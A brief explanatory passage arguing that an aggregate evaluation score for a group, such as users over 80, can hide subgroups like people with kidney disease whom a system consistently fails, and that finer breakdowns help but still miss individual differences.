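Even a precise group score is a poor guide to how well a system serves any one member of the group. A score of 60% for users over 80 could mean that each of them has a 60% chance of a good answer. It could also mean that the system always serves three in five well and always fails the others, perhaps because they have kidney disease. In that case, the score would overstate the risk to an 82-year-old woman with healthy kidneys and greatly understate the risk to her neighbour with kidney disease. Reporting results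 by kidney disease as well as age would give each woman a better estimate, but people with the same age and illness can still ask very different questions.
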